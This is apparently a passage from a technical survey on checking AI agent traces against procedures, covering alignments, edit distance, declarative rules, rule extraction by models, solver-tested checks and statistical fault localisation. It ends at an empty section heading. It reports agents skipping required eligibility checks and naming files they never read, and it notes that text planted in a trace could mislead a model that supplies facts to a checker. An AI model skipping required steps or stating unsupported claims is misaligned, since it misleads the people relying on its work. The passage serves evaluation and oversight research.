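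Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe three main techniques. The first derives rules from the model and checks each one, much like the checkers discussed so far. The second, token replay, steps through the model while reading the trace and records a step as missing if the model can't continue without it and the trace lacks it. The third, alignment, searches for the permitted run closest to the trace. Rehse and colleagues consider alignment the state of the art.

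### Matching a trace to a model

An alignment pairs the steps of the trace with those of a complete run of the model and marks gaps with ≫. *Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) defines three kinds of move. The costs below are the usual defaults, as given in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020).

| Move | In the trace | In the model | Meaning | Cost |
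|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous move | check | check | the steps match | 0 |
| Log move | check | ≫ | the trace has an extra step | 1 |
| Model move | ≫ | check | the trace lacks a step | 1 |

The cost of an alignment γ is the sum over its moves:

δ(γ) = Σ δ(m), for every move m in γ.

An optimal alignment has the lowest possible cost. The fitness score is 1 minus the ratio of that cost to the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches. If an agent at the refund desk skips the eligibility check, its five steps match five of the model's six. The optimal alignment costs 1, the worst case costs 5 + 6 = 11, and the fitness is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The alignment's single model move shows which check is missing and where it belonged, which the score alone doesn't show.

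An alignment has no move for a misplaced step, so it represents it as one missing step and one extra step. Rafiei and colleagues give an example from purchasing. The company must create a purchase order, send it to the supplier, receive the goods and the invoice in either order, and then pay. In one trace, the company sends the order only after the goods and invoice have arrived. The optimal alignment has two deviations, a missing sending step early and an extra one later. It is the only optimal alignment, because matching the late sending step would make both receipts missing in one place and extra in another, for a total of four deviations.

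### Two explanations at the same cost

When two neighbouring steps swap places, more than one explanation ties for the lowest total penalty. For example, the model may require A, B, C while the trace is A, C, B.

| Alignment | Row | | | | | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trace | A | ≫ | C | B | 2 |
| 1 | model | A | B | C | ≫ | |
| 2 | trace | A | C | B | ≫ | 2 |
| 2 | model | A | ≫ | B | C | |

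In alignment 1, B is misplaced because it is missing before C and extra after it. In alignment 2, C is the misplaced step. If A is reading the refund policy, B is checking eligibility and C is issuing the refund, then the agent checked too late under alignment 1 or issued the refund too early under alignment 2. A report that lists the extra step would list the check under alignment 1 and the refund under alignment 2.

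Raun and Awad (2022), in *I Will Survive*, describe such ties as a known problem with alignments, because the choice between equally good alignments can be nondeterministic. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) makes the result repeatable by always mapping a given trace to the same optimal alignment, though the choice of that alignment is still arbitrary.

Different costs can also break the tie. If an unmatched refund costs 3 and an unmatched check still costs 1, alignment 1 costs 2 and alignment 2 costs 6, so the check becomes the misplaced step. Rafiei and colleagues suggest setting costs by severity, since skipping a payment may be worse than sending too many letters. But the search minimises total cost, so a high cost makes it less likely to place the deviation at the steps the company cares about most. Costs based on severity may therefore be poorly suited to identifying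 which deviation occurred.

*Stochastic Alignments* (2025) also considers how likely each permitted run is. In its example, an auditor examines a trace from a travel approval process. One matching path contained two administrative steps missing from the trace, but had a probability of only 0.32%. When the auditor balanced likelihood against the number of edits, the method chose a more common path, which suggested instead that the employee had submitted the payment declaration too early, after the start of the trip rather than the end. Likelihood is a sensible tie-breaker, though an agent that has gone wrong may well have been doing something unusual.

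Alignments need a further adjustment if the run is still in progress, because a complete alignment would count every step the agent has yet to take as missing. Raun and Awad avoid this by using prefix-alignments, which don't require the model to reach its end. Ties can still occur, and the example trace in their paper has two equally good prefix-alignments.

### Edit distance to a reference run

The comparison is simpler if there is only one reference run. Elkoussy and Perez use a weighted edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence of calls into the other. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i reference calls and the first j observed calls. It is the smallest of three options:

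- D(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j), which pairs reference call i with observed call j;
- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats reference call i as missing;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats observed call j as extra.

If one of the sequences is empty, the distance is the number of calls in the other. The cost of pairing, s(i, j), is 0 if the calls are identical, 0.5 if only the arguments differ, and 1 if the tools differ. Their worked example has a distance of 1.5:

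| Reference run | Observed run | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tool_a`, x = 1 | `tool_a`, x = 9 | changed argument | 0.5 |
| – | `tool_c`, z = 0 | extra call | 1.0 |
| `tool_b`, y = 2 | `tool_b`, y = 2 | none | 0 |

Elkoussy and Perez use only the number, as part of a training reward. To locate the differences, a program would also have to record which option gave each minimum and trace those choices back from the end.

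Edit distance can pair two different tools at a cost of 1, which standard alignments can't do, and this sometimes helps. In one of Mohammadi's inserted faults, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A standard alignment has a cost of 2 and doesn't show which lookup is extra, since either could match the model's single lookup. The edit distance is 1, and only pairing the second lookup with the missing policy call achieves it, which correctly locates the inserted fault. For the swapped steps in A, C, B, however, pairing adds a third explanation with the same cost of 2, in which B and C are both wrong tools.

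Like the compliance score, the distance is a poor measure of harm. Refunding EUR 200 instead of EUR 180 changes one argument and adds 0.5 to the distance, while a harmless repeated lookup adds 1.

Some comparisons discard more information. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports whether a run matches the reference sequence exactly and whether it includes the required tools. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) ignores order and compares the set of tools in a run with the set that most successful runs used, on the grounds that order adds noise without making the measure more sensitive. That may be true for predicting failure, but this measure would miss a refund issued before the eligibility check, because that run uses the same tools as a correct one.

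### How hard is an alignment to compute?

Comparing a run with one reference run takes little computation. For a reference run of 50 calls and an observed run of 60, the program fills in a table of 51 × 61 = 3,111 cells. A model of the procedure can permit far more runs than anyone could list. If ten steps can occur in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible sequences.

Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, worked out how the difficulty of aligning a run with a model depends on the type of model. Many of their results concern Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. Several tokens can represent parallel work.

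| Type of model | Difficulty of finding an optimal alignment |
|---|---|
| Petri nets with at most one token per place, even if every run can finish properly | PSPACE-complete |
| Process trees, which nest sequences, choices, parallel parts and loops | NP-complete |
| Process trees in which each activity appears only once | polynomial time |
| Nets in which each step has one input and one output place, with a fixed limit on tokens | polynomial time |

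The refund procedure is in a class that is easy to align, because a tree for it needs each of the seven tools only once, with a choice between refund and escalation. A procedure that uses the same tool at two different points has no such guarantee, but these are worst-case results, and a short trace may still be quick to align. For most agents, the harder problem is likely to be writing a model that permits every acceptable run.

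### A rule that required the reference order

The ninth refund-desk rule, mentioned earlier, shows what happens when the model permits too little. Mohammadi wrote it to catch runs that repeat a lookup instead of making the policy call, a fault the other eight rules miss. It required runs to follow the sequence of the reference run: customer, order, policy for the right item, eligibility check, one refund or escalation, and a final reply. It caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs.

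That perfect score was guaranteed because a fixed script produced the correct runs and the rule copies that script. A language model does not follow a script, so the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that had passed the other rules. Of those 27 runs, 25 escalated more than once, 17 escalated without an eligibility check, and 2 looked up the customer twice, with some runs doing more than one of these.

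Mohammadi also tried a version that allowed extra calls, and it flagged only the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The extra calls in the other 10 runs were mostly repeated escalations. The written procedure doesn't forbid a second escalation, though it might waste someone's time.

Whether the 17 runs broke the procedure depends on which text counts as the specification. The procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving money, and an escalation moves none. An agent that sees another customer's name on the order also has a good reason to escalate without calling the eligibility tool. But under the request's wording, the agent must "confirm eligibility, and either issue the refund the policy allows or escalate". All 17 runs are then real departures, and they are silent faults because the customers did need to be escalated. In that case, the strict rule gave false alarms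 on 10 of the 30 remaining runs, or 33%. If the check is optional before an escalation, the rule gave false alarms on 27 of 47 runs, or 57%.

*In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) makes the general point that the meaning of an alignment depends on how much one trusts the log and the model. By Mohammadi's figures, 27 of the 47 runs were correct escalations, so 17 of those 27 skipped the check. The comparison can't show whether such a common omission is a systematic fault in the agent or a sign that the reference run contains a step that isn't strictly needed.

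*DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluators for relying mostly on a single reference path. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes two kinds of harmless variation between runs. Independent read-only calls can come in any order, and an argument such as the maximum number of search results can differ. *TIER* (2026) adds a third kind, the use of different tools that do the same job, and rejects similarity to a reference run as a criterion altogether. A model of the procedure with parallel branches could allow different orders, but someone would still have to anticipate the other variations.

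### Rules that leave the rest free

DECLARE, the language for process rules introduced earlier, permits whatever no rule forbids. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* therefore calls DECLARE models "open", and calls procedural models "closed" because they forbid whatever they don't specify. The table compares the two reference-order rules with a single DECLARE rule, which requires an eligibility check before any refund.

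| Run | Exact reference order | Reference order, extra calls allowed | Check before any refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks eligibility, then escalates twice | flagged | passes | passes |
| Escalates without a check | flagged | flagged | passes |
| Checks eligibility before reading the policy, then refunds | flagged | flagged | passes |
| Refunds, then checks eligibility | flagged | flagged | flagged |

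The third run takes a different route that the written procedure doesn't rule out. If the company also wants a check before escalations, it can add a rule, making the requirement an explicit decision rather than a side effect of the reference run.

A DECLARE rule also removes the tie between B and C, because its author must choose which step depends on the other. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists the relevant patterns. Under precedence, C cannot occur before B, so in the trace A, C, B the violation is at C. Under response, C must eventually follow B, so the same trace leaves B without its required successor. Only precedence fits the refund desk, since an ineligible customer should get an eligibility check but no refund. The refund is therefore the step at fault.

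An open rule could also have caught the faults for which Mohammadi wrote the ninth rule. The agent never read the policy in any of those 50 runs. A rule requiring a policy lookup in any run with a refund or an escalation would flag all 50. It would flag none of the 100 correct runs or the 30 agent runs that passed the lenient version. Mohammadi did not test such a rule, and it might flag some of the other 17 agent runs. It would also be worse at locating the fault, because a violation is established only when the run ends, whereas the edit distance points to the second lookup.

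DECLARE rules are not always tolerant, however. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) shows how to translate a workflow diagram into DECLARE rules. One of its patterns, alternating precedence, would require a new eligibility check before every further escalation, so it would reject most of the repeated escalations at the desk, as the ninth rule did.

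### Alignments on agent traces

Little work seems to apply alignments to agents, and none appears to use them to locate a faulty tool call. The closest paper, *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), compares written solutions to mathematics problems. A language model sorts the steps of each solution into 20 activities, such as "apply theorem". A program then builds a process model from a student model's solution and aligns a teacher model's solution with it. The result is a single score between 0 and 1, which omits the moves that would show where the solutions differ. A comparison of tool calls would not need a language model to label the steps.

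In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) apply process mining to recorded runs of real agents, but use replay instead of alignments. Their fitness score is the fraction of a run's steps that the model can follow. When they tried standard programs for learning models from traces, they often got "flower models", which permit almost any order. Almost any run, correct or not, would align with such a model without a mismatch. Their own models are stricter about order, but they learned these models from failed as well as successful runs, so a run can fit perfectly without following the procedure.

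*AgentLens* (2026) compares coding agents' runs with processes known to work, and aims to separate valid alternative routes from successes reached by a weak process. On 47 tasks, it classed 10.7% of passing runs as weak, many because the agent reached a solution by brute force. This kind of comparison reduces the penalty for taking a different route, but only if someone has collected enough good runs to cover the alternatives.

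Even for business processes, companies don't use conformance checking widely. Rehse and colleagues attribute this partly to the computation it requires, its focus on the order of steps over data and other matters, and its need for a process model, which a company may not have.

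## Where do the rules come from, and how can they be wrong?

A company without a process model usually still has a manual, a prompt or experienced staff, and someone can write rules from any of these. There are four main ways to do this, not counting procedures that a program infers from recorded runs.

| Source of the rules | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes them | Mohammadi's eight rules for the refund desk | The expert forgets a requirement |
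| A program derives them from a correct reference run | AgentLTL's six layers | The rules copy accidents of that run, such as the order of independent calls |
| A language model extracts them from a prompt or manual | AgentPex | The model drops a condition |
| A language model drafts them and a solver tests them | MANTRA | Two drafts share the same misreading |

The second method works for Elkoussy and Perez because they have a program that carries out each task correctly. Few companies have such a program, and those that do could often run it instead of the agent.

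### Writing the rules and giving the verdict

A language model is a judge model if it reads a run and decides whether the agent followed the rules, but not if it only writes the rules before anyone looks at the run. If the rules stay fixed and an ordinary program applies them, the same trace always gets the same verdict, even if a language model wrote the rules. An engineer can read the rule behind a reported violation, fix the rule if it is wrong, and recheck every old trace. If the rules concern only calls and results, the agent's explanations can't change the verdict.

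A deterministic rule can still differ from what the manual means. A bad rule makes the same mistake on every run it applies to, whereas a judge model's mistakes may vary between runs. This makes the rule's mistake easier to find, but it affects more verdicts until someone does.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) uses models in both roles. Its system, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. The extracting model may take only requirements stated explicitly in the prompt. It collects rules about what the agent says, the order of its actions, forbidden pairs of consecutive tool calls, and the arguments of those calls. The airline prompt from τ²-bench produced 68 rules about what the agent says and 36 about the order of its actions. For each request, a model also predicts a plan of tool calls and the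 final state.

Judge models then score the trace from 0 to 100 against each set of rules. The clearly deterministic part is the formula that combines the scores:

S = min(lowest critical score, Σ wᵢSᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the score for one set of rules and wᵢ its weight. The first term stops good scores elsewhere from hiding a critical failure. Many of the extracted rules don't need a judge. AgentPex stores each forbidden pair as two calls and a reason, for instance, and an ordinary program could search a trace for the two calls. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future systems send rules of this kind to programs and leave only questions of meaning to judge models.

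They applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one reported violation. Of the 723 violations reported for that model, 449 were of a single rule, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found the same behavior in a later Claude model without using a judge. Detecting other violations, such as subjective comments to the customer, does require interpreting the text.

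The predicted plans are harder to defend as rules. In one run, a customer asked the agent to find clashing flights and cancel the duplicates. The agent did so, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, which was a step in the predicted plan. The extra lookup may be good practice, but a step predicted by a model has less authority than an instruction the agent received.

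To test the extraction, the researchers checked one rule from each of ten extracted sets against the prompt. Nine matched fully, and the tenth had lost a condition. They also took ten passages from the prompts and found nine of them among the rules. With samples this small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. A lost condition can cause many false alarms. For example, if the refund desk's rule "escalate if the order has expired" became "escalate", a checker would flag every ordinary refund.

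The extracted rules must also stay the same from run to run. Sharma and colleagues describe extraction in one place as a separate model call for each trace and in another as a step done once for each prompt. Only extracting once per prompt ensures that two identical runs are checked against the same rules.

### Testing drafted rules with a solver

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe the procedure twice. The model first reads part of a manual, invents a request, and drafts checks for the resulting trace. It then writes a separate "world model", which states for each tool what must be true before a call and what becomes true afterwards. A solver, Z3, looks for traces of up to 16 calls on which the two descriptions disagree.

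| Search | The solver looks for a trace that | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | satisfies every check but breaks a tool's precondition | checks too lax, or world model too strict |
| Backward | satisfies the world model and all checks except one | that check too strict, or world model too lax |

One request was for a monitor that was in stock. The draft checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify the order. Z3 returned a two-call trace in which the agent assigned the worker first. The world model required the inventory check to come first, so the system added that requirement to the checks.

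Z3 can show that the descriptions disagree, but not which one matches the manual. A judge model decides that and proposes a repair, for up to five rounds. The judge only helps write the rules. Once a case is finished, an ordinary program grades every run.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases in six domains, including airline service, cabin safety and the work of a doctor in a video game. Of these, 297 passed both searches. The other 406 may still have been correct, because the world model could have been at fault or the repairs could have run out of time. The researchers inspected all 297 by hand and kept 285. The 12 they discarded (4%) give only a rough idea of how often validated checks were wrong, because they discarded some cases for being trivial and repaired faulty checks in others.

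They report finding no case in which the checks and the world model contained the same hallucination. However, one example in their paper appears to contain a serious error. The agent is asked to give a patient eye drops for irritation, but an inspection reveals a faint glow, which the manual lists as a sign of radiation poisoning and treats with anti-radiation medication. The checks instead require a medicine called "bed_rest", so an agent that followed the manual would fail.

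Six models attempted the finished cases five times each, and none complied consistently. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest on the telecom cases, passed 56.8% of its attempts there. The models failed 10,895 checks in total:

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| A call that an ordering check refers to was missing | 18% |
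| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent met none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

These results look like the opposite of AgentLTL's, in which order was the weakest layer for every model. The tasks are very different, but part of the contrast comes from the rules. AgentLTL counts a missing call as an order failure, while MANTRA gives it a separate category. An agent that skips lookups would therefore seem bad at ordering under AgentLTL's rules and good at it under MANTRA's.

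### Too strict or too lax

Most of the faulty checks that Anand and colleagues describe were too strict. One allowed only a single mineral test, although the manual sets no such limit. Another accepted only cookies as food for a diabetic patient, because the model had not seen the page that lists cake, yogurt and other suitable foods. Some checks required exact wording, so an address ending in "United Kingdom" would fail if the check expected "UK". Z3 could not catch these errors because the rejected alternatives broke no rule that would have exposed them.

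Correcting a rule that misses real violations can easily make it too strict. For example, under the cabin-safety manual, the crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat. A check that forbids one exact sentence would miss the same news in other words, but forbidding all announcements would also forbid harmless ones. No check on the announcement tool's exact arguments can express this requirement, because it concerns what the announcement means.

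Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, measured how often models misstate a requirement when they write it as a formal rule. Models produced 98 formalisations for four hardware designs. All were well formed, but only 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. A prover that accepted these rules as written certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied. Rules for a service desk are likely to be simpler than rules for hardware timing, so the error rate may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that a well-formed rule can easily misstate the requirement.

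Shashank distinguishes conformance, which means that the system satisfies the formal rule, from fidelity, which means that the rule expresses what its author wanted. Software can often prove conformance, but no procedure can prove fidelity. An example can disprove fidelity if two independently written versions of a rule give different verdicts on it, because at least one version must be wrong. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements between the two models that wrote the rules were real errors. Agreement was weaker evidence. Under a looser standard for accepting a rule, five violated requirements passed, and both models were wrong in four of those cases.

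### Rules that contradict each other

A set of rules can also be impossible to follow, sometimes only for certain inputs. In one of Shashank's examples, a shop wants a checkout function that follows seven rules. One rule makes shipping free from USD 50, and another requires that adding items to the cart never lower the amount charged. A cart worth USD 49.99 costs USD 54.98 with shipping, but adding one cent's worth of goods lowers the charge to USD 50.00.

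Three models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. They wrote between 134 and 745 tests for their own code and passed all of them, although each version of the code broke one of the shop's rules. The Formal Context Protocol (FCP), Shashank's system, found the two conflicting calls from the rules alone, before any code existed. It searches for an input x for which every possible behaviour y breaks some rule:

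for every y, there is a rule k such that (x, y) violates k.

The shop owner then has to decide which rule takes priority. The search can miss conflicts, so finding none does not prove the rules are consistent.

When two rules contradict each other, the checker attributes the fault to the agent, although the fault is in the rules. Suppose one rule at the refund desk requires a refund for every eligible order, and another says that orders above EUR 500 must go to a supervisor without a refund. On an eligible order of EUR 600, the agent has to break one of them. If it pays, the checker reports the refund step. If it escalates, the checker reports a missing refund at the end of the run. Tests with orders of EUR 500 or less would not reveal the contradiction.

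Shashank also studied an agent for a returns desk with seven tools and 11 rules. FCP lets the model propose any call and examines what the surrounding program does with it. A rule is "enforced" if the program guarantees it whatever the model proposes, "delegated" if it holds only when the model behaves properly, and "broken" if it can fail even when the model behaves properly. This classification shows where a trace checker is most needed. At Mohammadi's desk, the refund tool prevents a second refund on the same order, but checking eligibility first is delegated to the agent.

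### Rules satisfied for an empty reason

A rule can hold only because the run contains nothing for it to test, as DECLARE's precedence rule does in a run with no calls. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem when they tested whether agents based their answers on what the agents had read.

They chose 16 open-source Python projects and wrote ten questions about each, asking where a particular function or class was defined. The agents could list folders and read files. Three models answered every question twice under each of two prompts, which produced 1,917 valid traces. The default prompt told them to read the code and not rely on memory. The strict prompt allowed them to state only what they had read in a file, and otherwise to say that they didn't know. The rule was

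for every e in ent(a): e ∈ out(τ),

where ent(a) is the set of file paths, functions and other identifiers in the final answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those found in files that the agent read. A program extracts both sets, so the rule needs no judge. A path seen only in a folder listing doesn't count.

The rule catches the fault it was written for. When asked about a function in the plotting library matplotlib, one agent listed three folders and then named a plausible file it had never opened. The function was somewhere else, and the answer failed. But the answer "I don't know" contains no identifiers, so ent(a) is empty. A rule about every member of an empty set is always satisfied, so the refusal passes.

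The table below covers the strict prompt, with about 320 runs per model. The counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Model | Passed the rule | Refusals | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 175 | 28 (16.0%) | 13 | 134 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 11 (91.7%) | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42 | 30 (71.4%) | 11 | 1 |

For the two larger models, most passes were refusals. These refusals were legitimate because the prompt instructed the agent to prefer a refusal to an unsupported answer. Gemma's pass rate rose by 11.6 percentage points under the strict prompt, but the model read hardly any more files than before, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that more answers were supported by evidence.

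Most of the smallest model's passing answers named a file it had opened, but the function was defined elsewhere. The rule is therefore too lax as a test of correctness, though it was never meant to be one. It can also be too strict, because a single unsupported name makes a long answer fail. Under the default prompt, about half of the larger models' answers were correct but failed the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which decided whether the trace supported each answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. These figures are compatible because kappa subtracts the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach:

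κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. Two unrelated raters with these rates would both accept 0.209 × 0.064 = 1.3% and both reject 0.791 × 0.936 = 74.0%, so they would agree on about 75.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

The three published percentages also determine roughly how the verdicts overlapped:

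| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 2.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Rule rejects | 3.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

Nearly all of the agreement between the rule and the judge comes from answers that both rejected. Under the default prompt, agreement was above 97% for the two larger models, because both rejected almost everything, but only 53.9% for the smallest.

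Elkoussy and Perez infer that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. Their figures don't support this, because the rule rejected about three-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. If it had rejected none of them, the two would have disagreed on 20.9 − 6.4 = 14.5% of traces and agreed on 85.5%. One possible reason for the rejections is that the rule considered only files, while the judge's instructions allowed evidence from any tool result, including folder listings.

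The simplest way to prevent empty passes is to add a second rule that requires the answer to name a file, but this would fail every refusal, including the ones the prompt asked for. Where refusing is acceptable, a third verdict of "not triggered" is better, much like the null score for an untested software layer. MANTRA lets the rule writer choose between an ordering check that applies only if the later call occurs and one that requires both calls. FCP goes further and accepts a proof of a rule only after finding a case that triggers the rule.

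### When a model supplies the facts

Some rules depend on facts that a program can't easily read from a trace, such as whether a reply promises something the company doesn't offer. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the request into small questions. A program answers those it can from structured data such as prices and dates, and a model answers the rest. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and the solver Z3 determines whether the answers satisfy them.

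In their example, a customer wants a trip to Paris for at most USD 800 and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel stay must start on the arrival day. The agent books a flight for USD 450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for USD 300 from 15 March. The two requirements become

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which holds;
- flight → check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails.

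The run is therefore unsafe. The verdict is right, but the second formula is too lax. The customer asked for the stay to start on the arrival day, but the formula would also accept a hotel booked from 18 March. Z3 evaluates the formula correctly but can't check whether it matches what the customer meant.

Whether this design is judge-free depends on where the facts come from. A program could extract every fact in the Paris example, because each is a price, a date or the presence of a booking. Once someone had fixed the rules, the verdict would need no model. If the deciding fact is "the reply contains an unsupported promise", a model in effect decides whether the run passes, and the solver only derives the verdict from that model's answer. The model is then still a judge, although a narrow one whose individual answers a person can review.

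Splitting a judgement into small questions makes each one easier, but the errors can add up. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right in about 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰). The model that supplies the facts also reads parts of the trace, so text planted there could mislead it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the design is immune to persuasion because the solver doesn't use the agent's explanations, but this protects only the solver.

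FORMALJUDGE reports an average improvement of 16.6% over judge models. Three language models with access to the full traces decided the correct verdicts by majority vote, so the result measures agreement with a panel of judges. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the model used in both FORMALJUDGE and the judges it was compared with in the main experiment. Deliberately inserted faults, like Mohammadi's, would provide a more independent test.

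### Writing rules or labelling runs

Elkoussy and Perez point out that rule checking moves the work of evaluation from labelling answers to writing rules, but they did not measure how much work either takes. In principle, if a set of rules takes A hours to write and test, and a person takes c hours to label one run, the rules start to save time after A ÷ c runs. With invented but plausible figures of 40 hours for the rules and ten minutes per label, that happens after 240 runs. A busy service desk would pass that number quickly, though it would also have to update the rules whenever the policy changed.

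This calculation assumes that the rules apply to every run. The refund desk's rules do, because they refer to "the order" and "the authorised amount" rather than particular values. MANTRA's checks contain the names and numbers of one invented request. They are worth writing for a benchmark, where many models attempt the same task, but they don't apply to the next customer's request. The human-written criteria in τ²-bench have a similar limitation. Sharma and colleagues used 93 tasks with 1,145 criteria, or about 12 per task.

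Models can draft the rules at little cost, but someone still has to review the draft. AgentPex extracts the rules from a prompt with five model calls and about 35,000 tokens. Judging each run then takes about nine calls, 139 seconds and 1.9 cents, which an ordinary checker avoids. In Shashank's hardware study, the version of FCP that certified no violated requirement accepted only 31 of 104 rule readings on the reference designs and left the other 73 for a person. Anand and colleagues could discard the cases that their solver didn't validate, because a benchmark can do without them, but a company has to keep the parts of its refund policy that a model found hard to formalise.

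Checkers built from rules still need labels, because their error rate can only be measured on runs with known verdicts. Mohammadi's ninth rule, for example, looked faultless until a real agent took other routes. A company that writes rules should therefore label at least a small sample of real runs before relying on the rules, including successful runs that took an unusual route.

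## What can be located when there is no written specification?

A company without a written procedure usually still knows which of its agent's runs succeeded or failed, from test results or customer complaints. Statistical methods use those outcomes instead of rules. Some identify actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and others flag steps that differ from those in successful runs. The statistics don't require a judge model, but a language model often has to prepare the data first.

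### Counting actions in failed and passed runs

Spectrum-based fault localisation comes from software testing. Developers run many tests, record which lines of code each test executes (the "spectrum"), and rank the lines by how strongly they are associated with failing tests. To apply the idea to agents, researchers treat runs as tests and actions as lines of code.

One of the best-known formulas is Ochiai, which software researchers borrowed from molecular biology, according to Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*. If F runs failed in total, and an action appears in f failed runs and p passed runs, then

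Ochiai score = f ÷ √(F × (f + p)).

The table gives the scores for an agent that failed a task 10 times and passed it 10 times.

| Failed runs with the action | Passed runs with the action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 9 ÷ √(10 × 12) | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 ÷ √(10 × 20) | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 ÷ √(10 × 5) | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 ÷ √(10 × 1) | 0.32 |

An action that appears in all 20 runs can't explain why only half of them failed, yet it scores 0.71. An action that appears in five failed runs and no passed ones gets the same score, although it is a much better lead. A score of 0.71 is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it sounds. The last row's low score is sensible because the action's single occurrence could be chance. Tarantula, an older formula, would give that action the maximum score of 1.

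Counting actions also misses faults caused by skipped steps. Suppose the refund agent usually fails because it skips the eligibility check, so the check appears in 1 failed run and all 10 passed ones. The check scores 0.10 and ranks near the bottom of the list. To find the fault, someone would have to add "no eligibility check" to the list as a separate item.

### FAMAS

An agent rarely words the same action the same way twice, so its actions are harder to match across runs than lines of code are across tests. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to match them. Its method, FAMAS, starts with one failed run and repeats the task 20 times. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, splits each log into chunks and rewrites it as a list of triples of agent, action and resulting state. It then merges triples from the same agent that mean the same thing. An ordinary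 program then counts and ranks the triples.

In one example from Ge and colleagues, a multi-agent system had to find a number in a University of Leicester paper about a dragon's diet. It made a badly worded web search at step 3 and a similar one at step 21. When they repeated the task, the failed runs often contained the same kind of search, while the successful runs used a better one. A judge model had instead picked out step 11, where the log contained a "file not found" error.

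FAMAS doesn't use Ochiai but a related formula with extra multipliers. One of them increases the score of an action that occurs n times in the original failed run:

α = 1 + log(n) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.9).

An action that occurs once gets α = 1, and one that occurs twice gets α = 7.6. This is a large increase, since the other two multipliers together can raise a score at most fourfold. This weighting suits failures like the one above, where the system keeps retrying a bad search, but it could also push a harmless repeated action to the top.

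Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on the 184 failed runs of Who&When. The table shows how often each method ranked the right action first.

| Method | 126 runs of automatically generated systems | 58 runs of a hand-built system | All 184 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| Best judge model, given the task's correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
| Ochiai, on FAMAS's triples | 19.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
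| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |

FAMAS had the best overall result of the 13 methods compared, but its advantage comes from the hand-built system, whose runs are longer. On the generated systems, whose runs take at most about ten steps, plain Ochiai did hardly better than chance, and FAMAS fell slightly behind a judge model that had the correct answer.

The comparison may also make FAMAS look better than it is, because FAMAS ranks merged triples, whereas the judge models had to name a step. In the dragon example, steps 3 and 21 are the same kind of action with the same kind of result. A triple that covers both would identify the bad search but not the decisive step, the one that would have saved the run if corrected.

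Repeating the runs is slow. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average and 248 minutes for the hand-built system, almost all of it spent rerunning tasks and preparing the logs. FAMAS still worked reasonably well with 5 repeats instead of 20, finding the right action in an average of 46 runs instead of 54.

Some of the repeats also have to succeed. If none do, p is always 0, so Ochiai ranks actions by how common they are and Tarantula gives every action the same score. Tarantula found the right action in only 2.2% of the runs, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to tasks with no successful repeats.

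### Three student projects

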